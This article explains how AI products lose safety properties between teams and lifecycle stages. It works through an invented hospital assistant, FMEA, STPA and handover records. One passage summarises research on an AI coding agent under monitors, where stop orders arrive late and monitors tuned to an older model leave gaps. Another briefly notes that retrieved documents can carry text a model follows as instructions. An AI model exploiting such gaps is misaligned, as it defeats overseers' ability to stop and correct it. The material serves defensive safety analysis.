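# How AI systems lose safety properties between lifecycle stages and teams, and how to prevent it

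## Safety properties, components, and the stages and teams they pass through

Companies usually assemble an AI product from parts made by different people at different times. One firm trains a general model, another adapts it to a particular trade, somebody else supplies a filter, and the customer's staff connect the parts to their existing screens and databases. Any of these teams may build in a protection and test it carefully, but the finished product can still lack it because another team later changed a part, reused it under other conditions, or relied on something nobody had checked. Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in flight control and nuclear reactors. In AI, safety audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them are still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

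A *safety property* is a statement about what the whole system must always or never do, precise enough to test. A *component* is any part with its own maker or version, such as a dataset, a model, a filter, a prompt (the standing instructions that go to a model along with the user's words), a tool or an interface. The *base model* is the general model that a supplier delivers before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and *fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples. A *filter* is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. A *downstream developer* is a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The *integrator* is the team that joins the components into the system people use.

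### An invented example

A hypothetical AI assistant at a hospital drafts replies to patients' messages. A supplier provides the base model, and a software firm sells the hospital a fine-tuned version. A filter checks incoming messages for emergencies, a search tool finds passages in the hospital's guidelines, and a message queue shows nurses what is waiting. The hospital's IT department, as the integrator, has joined these parts together.

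The safety property is that a message describing a possible emergency always reaches a nurse within five minutes, and that the assistant never answers such a message alone. A tester can check the time limit by sending a message about crushing chest pain and timing how long a nurse takes to open it. "The assistant is safe for patients" would be useless as a safety property because no test could contradict it. Clinicians have to write down what counts as a possible emergency before anyone can build a set of test messages, and passing a thousand tests would not prove that the property always holds.

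### Why the property belongs to the whole system

None of the assistant's components has this property on its own. The base model has no information about whether a nurse is on shift. The filter can flag a message, but another component has to act on the flag. The queue displays whatever arrives, including emergencies that the filter missed.

The usual definition of safety already includes the system's surroundings. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses wording from an international standard, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. In engineering, a *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, and hazard analysis is the systematic search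 for such states. In the hospital, the hazard is an unread emergency message, which leads to harm if the patient is having a heart attack and waits for the reply.

Safety engineers describe safety as *emergent*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, defines an emergent property as one that is simple to describe at the level of the composed system but awkward, if not impossible, to describe at the level of its parts. The five-minute rule, for example, would be hard to restate as a fact about the numbers inside a language model. The paper classes benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment" as component-level properties, along with tests of how a model copes with disturbed inputs. Such scores are useful because people can measure them, but they describe only a part of the system. The same problem applies to a very large model,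 which looks like a single part but combines a great many components, inputs and human decisions.

*When Openness Fails* (2025), which draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, attributes a car's safety to the connection between the brake and the self-driving software, the required braking distance, and feedback such as dashboard alerts. The most capable AI services have a similar structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response among the processes around a model, and raises the possibility that these interact in ways nobody would notice by analysing each alone.

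Where a system is used matters as much as how its parts are connected. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designers limit its force and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may well be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics, lets engineers analyse a part independently of its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this hard. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive each wheel separately, the rear axle alone, or various mixtures, and covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. This is only an anecdote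 from experienced engineers, but a general language model has far more uses than a motor.

*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They blame the assumption that safety is a model property for much of current practice, including companies' heavy spending on attacking their own models before release and policymakers' search for an amount of computing power above which a model counts as risky. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some interventions make sense inside the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding where to place them takes skill.

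The reply seems right about where to put safeguards. A supplier can sensibly train a base model to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and every product built on that model may benefit. But this training doesn't determine whether a nurse sees the message within five minutes. So even when a model contains a safeguard, examining the model alone may not show whether the whole system has the safety property.

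The maker of a component can honestly offer only a conditional claim. The *guarantee* is what the evidence shows the component does, and the *assumptions* are the conditions outside the component that must hold for that evidence to count. Suppose the filter's maker shows that the filter flags 99 of every 100 emergency messages in a test set. That rate is the guarantee, and the assumptions are that patients write roughly as the people in the test set did, that the whole message reaches the filter, and that somebody acts on a flag. A *safety case*, the structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to combine many such claims and show that each condition holds.

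### The stages, and who decides at each

A product goes through up to eight stages between the first data and daily use. Some products skip compression, and in a small company one person may hold several of the roles below.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually decides | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | People collect, clean and label the examples a model learns from | Data engineers, data providers, experts in the subject | The supplier gathers general text; the software firm gathers old patient messages and replies |
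| Base model | A supplier trains and tests a general model | The supplier's machine-learning researchers | The supplier, with no particular hospital in mind |
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains the model further for one use | The downstream developer's machine-learning engineers | The software firm teaches it to draft replies |
| Compression | Engineers shrink the model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs faster or more cheaply | Whoever runs the model and pays for the machines | The software firm, to cut costs |
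| Integration | A team connects the model to filters, search, tools and screens | The integrator | The hospital's IT department |
| Release | Managers decide that the system may go to its users | Product owners and senior managers, with legal or safety staff | Hospital management and senior clinicians |
| Operation | People use the system; staff watch it and respond to problems | Operators and their managers | Nurses, and the manager who sets the night rota |
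| Update | Someone changes a component after release | The maker of that component, sometimes without asking the integrator | Any of the above |

NIST divides the lifecycle into broader stages: design (which includes collecting data), development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Development needs to be divided further because separate companies may train the base model, fine-tune it and compress it. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that the guidance then available could not adequately address third-party AI, or models that one team trains in one domain and another fine-tunes for a different one. Testing has no row in the table because it belongs in every stage. NIST places testing throughout the lifecycle and would ideally have one group carry out the tests and another validate the result.

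Some people whose decisions affect a safety property do not think of themselves as working on AI. For example, the manager of the night rota determines whether anyone is there to open a message within five minutes, but may never have heard of the rule.

A *handover* is the point at which one team passes a component, and responsibility for using it, to another. Both teams often lack relevant knowledge. According to NIST, organisations that develop an AI system often have no information about how others will use it, and those that deploy it may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The developer may also not share its methods of measuring risk.

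NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that "the best intentions within one dimension of the AI lifecycle can be undermined" through interactions with decisions and conditions in later activities. The reason it gives is that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the other parts. The passage is in MAP, the part of the framework about understanding a system's context before measuring its risks. NIST wrote the framework after three workshops and several rounds of public comment, but it cites no case or count for this claim, which is therefore informed professional judgement rather than a measured result. NIST is now revising the framework. The changes that the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and they give no obvious reason to drop the passage.

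### Four ways to lose a property

**The component changed after someone tested it.** The evidence then applies to a version no longer in use. *The week after the hospital tests the emergency filter, its maker ships a new version that no longer flags messages about breathlessness.* *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as one reason traditional safety cases fit AI badly. The owner of an application often depends on a language model that another company can update at any time, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration that passed. Prompts, search tools and working routines also strongly shape a model's behaviour, so a reworded prompt counts as a change too. The usual defence is a *regression test*, a stored test that someone reruns after each change to check whether a property still holds, but it helps only if the people who keep the test hear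 about the change.

**An assumption was false, or stopped being true.** The components may all be unchanged since the test. *The filter's maker tested it on messages in English, and the hospital opens a clinic where many patients write in Polish.* No version number changes, so a team that watches only for software changes will miss the problem. In the playbook for its framework, NIST tells organisations to expect others to reuse and repurpose widely deployed AI tools, whatever the makers intended. If the maker writes down the assumption about language, the hospital can at least check it before the clinic opens.

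**Each team thought the other was responsible.** *The software firm expects the hospital to watch for unread emergency messages, the hospital expects the firm's software to raise an alarm, and at four in the morning a message waits for an hour.* NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system. That is a fair ethical position, but it is risky to plan work that way because a shared duty may be assigned to nobody. NIST's framework also asks each organisation to document roles and lines of communication, but here the gap is between two organisations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, describes a meeting of more than 400 participants on incidents with what the agency now calls super intelligence. It still lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

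**Components that work individually can fail in combination.** *The filter may take up to two minutes and the queue refreshes every four, so together they can take six minutes, even though each meets its specification and could pass all of its maker's tests.* A part that improves the system in one respect can also weaken it in another. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives the example of retrieval, the technique behind the hospital's guideline search. Retrieval may make answers more accurate, but it also brings in documents, which can contain text that the model follows as an instruction. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

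In practice the four overlap. An update to the base model may break an assumption that the filter's maker relied on, while each company thinks the other has checked. Separating them is still useful, because a team that guards well against one may have no defence against another. For example, rerunning the filter's tests every night would not reveal the six-minute delay.

### Where a failure enters and where it shows

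People may notice a failure several stages after it originated. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that operate browsers, files and other software on a person's behalf, makes the distinction between where a failure originates and where it appears central to its analysis. When such a system recovers badly from an error during operation, the cause may be its training, overly broad permissions granted at deployment, or later drift that nobody tested. Chen and colleagues warn that treating every risky action as a fault in the model's reasoning at that moment hides where a control would have worked. They offer their scheme as an aid to analysis and do not claim to have traced the causes of real incidents with it.

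In the hospital, the problem could begin with the data. Suppose that before the assistant existed, patients with urgent symptoms telephoned, so the old messages that the software firm collected contain almost no emergencies. The fine-tuned model learns to draft calm, helpful replies to everything. The release tests do not expose this, because the filter catches the emergencies first. A year later, an update to the filter lets an emergency through, and the model drafts a paragraph about indigestion for a man with pain spreading down his arm. The draft looks like all the others in the queue, so a hurried nurse may well approve it. Staff who check the log afterwards will see that the filter failed. The hospital can repair it that afternoon, but the model will still have seen almost no emergencies in its fine-tuning.

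## Finding where a safety property can be lost

In the missing-emergencies example, the hospital learns about the gap in its training data only after the filter has failed. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and medical devices try to find such weaknesses on paper, before anyone uses the product. Some list how each part might fail. Others start with the harm and work back through the people and machines that should prevent it. This second method also covers handovers, which a list of parts tends to leave out.

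### Listing the failures of each part

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) dates from 1940s military engineering. An analyst lists what each component must do and the ways it can go wrong, called failure modes. For each one, the analyst records the effect, the cause and how someone would detect it. The analyst then scores, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur and how hard the failure is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

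Suppose the hospital's analyst considers a filter that misses messages about breathlessness and scores it 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which multiply to 252. A frozen queue screen is just as severe but rarer and much easier to notice, so it scores 9, 2 and 2, or 36, and the team works on the filter first. Multiplying the scores can produce a misleading ranking, because a fatal failure scored 10, 2 and 2 comes to 40, while a moderate nuisance scored 4 on all three comes to 64. Still, the method makes people look at every part and gives them an order in which to work on the problems.

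FMEA could easily miss the six-minute delay, though, because the filter and the queue both work as specified and so have no failure to record. An alert analyst could add a row for the whole chain, since FMEA also works on processes, but starting from a list of parts wouldn't prompt them to.

### Accidents in which the parts worked

Leveson has argued for decades that reliable parts do not make a safe system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI and describes a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In that sense the automation worked as designed. Leveson also claims that nearly all serious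 software accidents over two decades came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe repeats this claim without a count, so it is best read as Leveson's judgement from studying a great many accidents.

The 737 MAX crashes are closer to the problem of handovers. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. The evidence from the tanker may have been good, but it depended on assumptions that did not hold in the 737. The same paper describes the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. Some people among the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew that rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation never considered that risk together with its others.

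People chose these cases after the accidents, when it is easy to see which warning mattered. The cases can't show that better analysis would have prevented the accidents, and Boeing's industry has unusually long experience of hazard analysis. But they do show why an analyst should look at what teams tell each other as well as what they build.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) with accidents of this kind in mind. It treats safety as a problem of control. People and devices are supposed to keep the system out of dangerous states, and the analyst looks for ways they could lack the authority, information or time to do so. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook sets out four steps.

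The analysts begin with *losses*, meaning harm to things that the people concerned value and are not willing to lose. The hospital's main loss is a patient's death or injury, and it might add lost privacy and lost nurses' time. From the losses the analysts derive the hazards. Leveson defines a hazard a little more strictly than the general definition does, as a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. Dobbe points out that this restricts the list to states the system should never be in, which designers can then try to rule out. The hospital has two hazards: a possible emergency message that is still unread after five minutes, and a reply to such a message that no nurse has checked. A heart attack isn't a hazard in this sense, because the designers have no control over it.

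The next step is a diagram of who controls what. A *controller* may be a person, a team or a device, and a *control action* is anything it does to constrain what it controls. *Feedback* is the information the controller gets back from what it controls. Arrows for control actions point down, and arrows for feedback point up. The table gives the same information for the hospital.

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback that returns |
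|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's maker | The filter | Releases new versions | Its own test results, but nothing from the hospital |
| Hospital IT department | The filter and the queue | Sets the flagging threshold and the refresh rate | Error logs |
| Filter | The queue | Marks a message as urgent | None |
| Manager of the night rota | Nurses' duties | Assigns a nurse to the queue | Reports of absence, but no waiting times |
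| Nurse | Replies to patients | Approves, edits or discards a draft; telephones the patient | The patient's answer, if there is one |

The last column already shows some problems. For example, a nurse who notices an emergency that the filter missed has no way to tell the filter's maker, so the maker may go on believing the filter works well.

Leveson uses *process model* to mean whatever a controller believes or assumes about the thing it controls. Dobbe lists four conditions for adequate control: the controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a reasonable model of how the system behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly using a risk-classification system. In his reading, the system contained no model of what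 a false accusation would do to a household. The manager of the hospital's night rota can act but lacks at least two of the other conditions, because the manager has never heard of the five-minute rule and receives no figures on waiting times.

The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, those that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts take each action in the diagram and consider what happens if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it wrongly or at a moment when it is dangerous, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Two entries for the hospital are:

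- **Untested update:** the filter's maker releases a new version too early, before the hospital has run its emergency messages through it, so that emergencies may stay unread.
- **Unstaffed queue:** the manager of the night rota does not assign a nurse to the queue during hours when patients can send messages, so that emergencies stay unread.

Each entry names a controller, an action, how the action is unsafe, the context and the hazard. In both entries, the hazard can occur without any component breaking. The update may even improve the filter's average score.

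Finally, the analysts work out *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could produce each unsafe control action. The untested update could happen because the contract lets the maker change the filter without notice and the IT department believes the old version is still running. Or the maker may test carefully, but on a collection with few messages about breathlessness, because no hospital has ever sent back the ones the filter missed. The queue could go unstaffed because the manager thinks the software firm's product raises an alarm by itself.

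The hospital can turn these scenarios into requirements. It could insist on notice of every update and keep the old version until the new one passes. It could also have the system phone the ward when a flagged message has waited three minutes. The phone call would follow one of Leveson's design principles, to provide more than one path so that a single error cannot stop a person from acting.

### Adapting the method to AI teams

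Analysts first used STPA mostly on machinery whose capabilities stayed fixed once it was in service. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps the four steps but changes what goes into them.

One change in PHASE is that analysts draw boundaries around processes such as preparing the data, developing the model and using the product. Developers choose the data, the design and the tests but have little direct control over what a model learns, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model leaves few actions to analyse. With the wider boundaries, teams appear in the diagram as controllers, alongside filters and learning algorithms. The same part can also have different roles. A warning system that a doctor may ignore gives the doctor feedback, but if the hospital requires the doctor to follow it,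 it belongs above the doctor in the diagram.

PHASE also adds a class of loss scenarios for capabilities that change, where a team retrains or updates the model, or people begin to use it more widely, but the safeguards stay the same. Rismani and colleagues describe this class as unique to AI, though an experienced STPA analyst might file it under "the controller's process model is out of date". A separate heading is still a sensible reminder, because the change may happen in another company and not appear on the hospital's own diagram.

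They tried the approach on three systems. The simplest was a linear model from the Netherlands that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, in preterm infants before doctors suspect it. The lead author met the developer and a data scientist and otherwise relied mainly on the project's published paper. One easily overlooked hazard was that the training data might contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For instance, if doctors order a certain test when they are worried, the model could score well by detecting their worry but give no early warning. The analysis traced several scenarios to developers who made technical choices without timely advice from clinicians.

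For a Canadian research project on automated insulin dosing, the lead author met regularly for seven or eight months with two researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Their algorithm would set the dose, a pump would deliver it and a sensor would report the patient's glucose level. The analysis of the device in operation identified 17 unsafe control actions, all of which involved too much or too little insulin. In one scenario, the sensor takes readings more or less often than expected. Separate tests of the sensor and the algorithm can miss this kind of mismatch.

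The third case, text-to-image software that artists use to draw storyboards for videos, drew on interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models and on workshop discussions with 15 artists. It produced the most material on relations between teams. In one scenario, the team that writes safety requirements has too many reviews at once and delivers its new filters late, so the product team launches with the old ones. In another, filter thresholds tuned for a different use stay in place because nobody has time to change them or clearly owns them. The product team may also receive no results from the filter that screens finished images, so it cannot tell whether its settings work.

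Rismani and colleagues report that missing feedback between teams was a common cause across the three cases. Model developers often use datasets that another group collected and processed at a different time, and what they learn about the data never reaches that group. The finding is plausible and fits what NIST wrote about people who cannot see the other parts of the process. But the lead author did all three analyses, with comments from experts and co-authors, and people who search a diagram for missing arrows are likely to find some. The researchers also chose cases partly because they could work closely with the teams. In the sepsis project, the same people collected and processed the data, so the gap cannot always be there.

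### How it compares with a list of failures

The PHASE paper takes its text-to-image case from an earlier study that compared two methods, though it doesn't compare its own results with another method's. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to data processing, to the integration of the image model with its filters, and to an artist's use of the product. The study found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA in data processing, and 14 and 16 in integration.

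The totals reveal little because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different things to count. The contents of the lists are more informative. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. With STPA, they also found failures between teams, such as safety requirements that arrive too late for the product team to build the filters. FMEA gave them less reason to look for organisational causes, although one FMEA entry attributes unfiltered sensitive data to the lack of any requirement to filter it.

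This is weak evidence for preferring STPA. One person led both analyses with the same information, so whatever she noticed with one method could help her with the other. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Neither this study nor the PHASE paper measures whether an analysis prevented any harm, and the sepsis and insulin systems were still in research. For now, the main reasons to use STPA are its logic and its record in other industries.

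### Safeguards that weaken together

A diagram describes the system only as it was when someone drew it. According to Leveson's sixth lesson, as Dobbe reports it, systems tend to move towards higher risk, and this movement is predictable enough to detect with *leading indicators*, measurements that worsen before an accident. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had found that defences are especially likely to decay when pressure to save money dominates.

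*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how this might happen at an AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, and where automatic monitors and human reviewers check the agent's work. The analysis showed that a correct order to stop the agent could still arrive after the harm, because a signal sat in a queue or approval took too long.

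They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a method for studying how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause problems even when nothing has broken. In one pattern, staff spend several months granting exceptions to the agent's restrictions, removing alerts that have never caught anything, and leaving the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety, so several layers of protection may weaken at once. In a second pattern, replacing the model can suddenly open a gap in protection because the monitors are still tuned to the old one. This pattern applies directly to any downstream developer whose supplier updates the base model.

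To find out who was supposed to prevent such decay, Carlucci and colleagues analyzed AI companies' published safety frameworks with STECA, a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a written plan. The frameworks describe access controls and restricted environments in some detail, but don't identify who keeps the rules behind them up to date. They identify someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may still have people in these roles. The analysis is of a generic company and uses only public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed any of the patterns in practice.

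### A register of assumptions

The hospital can guard against this kind of decay by keeping a list of the assumptions its safety property depends on. PHASE doesn't include such a list, but its loss scenarios supply most of the entries. Each assumption needs an owner, a check that could show it to be false, and the date the check was last done. In early October 2026, the hospital's list might look like this.

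| Assumption | Owner | Check | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter now running is the version the hospital tested | Head of IT | Compare the version numbers every night | 6 October 2026 |
| Patients write in languages on which the maker tested the filter | Manager of patient services | Count the languages in 200 recent messages each month | 1 September 2026 |
| The filter and the queue together take less than two minutes | Integration engineer | Time a test message at the busiest hour | 28 September 2026 |
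| A nurse is watching the queue at every hour | Manager of the night rota | Send an unannounced test emergency each week, at night | Never |
| Nurses read the patient's message before approving a draft | Chief nurse | Put faulty drafts into a practice queue and count the approvals | 14 July 2026 |

The hospital should begin with the fourth row, because nobody has ever checked that assumption and the whole five-minute rule depends on it. The second row is overdue for a check, which would matter a lot if the new clinic with Polish-speaking patients opened in September. The system described so far would fail the third row's check because of the six-minute delay. The hospital would have to speed up both the filter and the queue before it could truthfully keep that row in the register.

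An owner has to be a person with the power to act when a check fails, such as by bringing back the old filter or closing the message service for the night. The last row needs particular care because if managers punish nurses who approve faulty drafts, nurses will learn to recognise the practice queue and say nothing about the pressure they are under. According to Dobbe, a common reason people don't use reporting systems is fear that the information will be used against them.

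Teams leave some assumptions out of a register because they look like technical details. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a US model for finding patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers were already worried about bias. "Cost reflects need" would have been a good entry in a register, with a check against medical records for each group of patients.

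### Time, and who does the analysis

A team with a release date may find this slow. In the text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours analyzing each stage with STPA, or 30 to 36 hours for three stages, on top of the interviews and workshops. FMEA took about as long. These analyses were illustrations, and a thorough analysis of a working product would surely take longer. PHASE suggests starting with a diagram of only three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions, which a small company could manage. The team then needs to revisit the analysis whenever the diagram changes.

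The objection that results depend on the analyst is harder to answer. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different people working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists, but they do not report having tried it. Until somebody tries this, a hospital that receives an STPA report has no good way of knowing how much a second team would have added, and a short list of hazards could mean either that the design is safe or that the analyst stopped early.

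STPA also doesn't rank the loss scenarios it finds. A hospital with 40 scenarios and money to deal with five still has to judge how likely and how serious each one is. FMEA's scores are flawed, but they are a starting point for that discussion. It seems reasonable to use STPA for the connections between teams and components, and FMEA for a part such as the filter, whose failures people can count.

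Who takes part matters a great deal. If the hospital's IT department drew the diagram alone, it could write "maker tests each update" on an arrow without knowing that the maker's test messages are all in English. Only the maker can tell the department that, and only the manager of the night rota knows that the nurse on duty also covers another ward from three until five.

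## Handing a component to another team or company

The hospital's IT department may not learn that the filter's test messages are all in English unless the two organisations discuss it at the handover. Since 2020, several research groups have interviewed people who build AI products about how teams share this kind of information. In these accounts, the receiving team often gets less information than it needs and sometimes doesn't look for what is missing.

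### What developers check when they choose a model

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that somebody else trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the answers with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

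The developers knew about the risks. In the survey, 97% rated the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, and 96% said the same of the data behind the original model. But only five of the 16 interviewees described reading up on a model's weaknesses before using it, and only three described looking at what the datasets contained. Another three considered who would use the software and what those people might find sensitive. Fourteen tested for failures later. Half of the interviewees relied on their suppliers of models, data or services to have taken precautions, and one said that with a model from Meta you don't really need to think much about the ethical side.

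Later testing makes up for this only if the developers know what to test. If the hospital's software firm picks a base model because its maker has a good reputation, the firm may never find out that nobody has tested the model on messages from patients.

The evidence for weak early checks is thinner than the evidence for high awareness. It comes from the 16 interviews, because the survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and reading about the model and its data was not one of them. Some developers may also have read the documentation without mentioning it. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, and 13 took part. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Only two of the 16 worked on safety-critical software, so a firm that sells to hospitals might well be more careful.

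Survey respondents rated poor documentation 4.26 out of 5 as a difficulty, tied with staff shortages for the highest score. Yet 24% to 34% of them, depending on the kind of risk, gave low priority to writing documentation themselves. They also gave irresponsible or unintended use of the software their lowest importance score, 4.21, although it appeared in 30.9% of the incidents. That comparison is rough because the public can see misuse far more easily than a flaw in a dataset, but it suggests that developers should tell the next team which uses they intended.

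### Earlier studies of data, requirements and responsibility

Poor documentation was already causing trouble before most companies built on large language models. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the US, and East and West Africa who worked on problems such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, a series of events in which a problem with data causes further damage later on. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear, almost always after the system had gone into use.

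Eleven people described cascades that began with poor documentation between organisations. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because details of how it was collected were missing and collaborators changed the format without understanding the context. Another team, collecting data in a Nordic ocean, saved a large part of its dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break. This count covers people who reported such a problem, so it doesn't show what share of AI projects have one.

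For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, about how teams divide the work. Some model-building teams found that another team had changed a data source without telling them. In-house model teams almost never got an agreement on the format, quality or quantity of the data they would keep receiving. Even when a company hired a data team specially, the two sides often discussed their expectations without writing them down. One interviewee had sent the same unclear instructions to several labelling companies and received widely different labels.

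Model teams also rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and only two interviewees from model teams had received requirements about fairness. In one project, the model team and the product team had different assumptions about the inputs, which they discovered only after long discussions late in the work. Ordinary words also caused confusion, such as "performance", which data scientists may use to mean accuracy and many software engineers take to mean response time. In the hospital, both sides could accept a contract that promised "high performance" from the filter without settling anything about the five-minute rule.

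Often, no team was responsible for testing the whole system. Several model teams told Nahar and colleagues that their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy. But in several organisations, the product team also had no plan to test the complete system, or tested it only ad hoc. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any measurements from their products in use, so the others would have struggled to notice what they had missed.

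The study included few managers and no clients, and in several organisations the researchers heard from only one person. Most of the organisations sold digital products or services, so *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) examines the same subject in the semiconductor industry. It also cites focus groups in which practitioners said engineers and data scientists should jointly specify the interface between a model and the surrounding software.

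Poor communication doesn't fully explain why people leave such gaps. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022, revised 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers generally accepted that AI systems could do harm, but thought somebody else in the chain should deal with it. One had assembled a translation system from existing parts as a demonstration. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts because other people had made them, and he expected the engineers who used his system to know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who put it into service.

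Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity allows large groups to build complicated things, and no engineer could inspect every part. But engineers may come to treat the limits of their module as the limits of their responsibility. To the interviewees, this was simply how the work was organised, and they didn't seem to be making excuses. The sample was small and included only one woman, and interviews can't show how often the attitude leads to harm. Still, this attitude would explain why competent, well-meaning staff may pass on a component without mentioning a problem they know about.

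According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025), the lack of robust records across AI supply chains makes it difficult to tell where a failure began or who can repair it, so each company can plausibly blame another.

### What a handover record should contain

These findings suggest keeping a short record with every component that changes hands. It needs at least six items:

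- **The exact version.** A product name isn't enough if the maker can alter the product and keep the name. The record should identify the model file or dated release, and every earlier component that went into it.
- **The configuration tested.** The record should list the prompt, filters, tools and settings that were present during the tests.
- **The assumptions.** The maker should list all of them, such as the language of the messages or the presence of a nurse.
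- **Known failures.** These need enough detail for the receiving team to try them out.
- **Permitted changes.** The receiving team needs to know what it can alter before the evidence stops applying.
- **Who must be told of a change.** The record should name a person or post on each side and say how much notice to give.

The last item matters because a record goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the component. It also stops each side from assuming that the other is responsible. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to map the responsibilities of people who build and operate safety-critical AI. It cites an argument that organisations should build responsibility into their structure while they develop a system. If a hospital decides who should pass on a warning only after an accident, the decision comes too late to prevent that accident.

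The interview studies recommend better documentation because practitioners said its absence had hurt them, but none of the studies measured whether written records prevent failures. A record may also go unread, which seems likely if few developers study a model before choosing it. As a precaution that takes little effort, the receiving team can try to reproduce one known failure before it accepts the component. If the failure doesn't appear, the team may have received a different version or connected it differently.

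### Model cards, system cards and interface agreements

AI developers already publish two kinds of document that cover some of this. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short description of a model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template covers the model's version, the uses it is intended for, the uses it is unsuitable for, the data, and test results for different groups of people. A *system card* is usually a longer report that a company publishes with a major model, describing how the model was tested and the safeguards in the company's own service.

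The car industry has a closer equivalent to a handover record. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and a supplier that share safety work sign a *development interface agreement*. It names a safety manager at each company, divides the safety activities between them, and lists the documents they must exchange. If the supplier of a braking controller finds a safety problem during development, it has to tell the carmaker.

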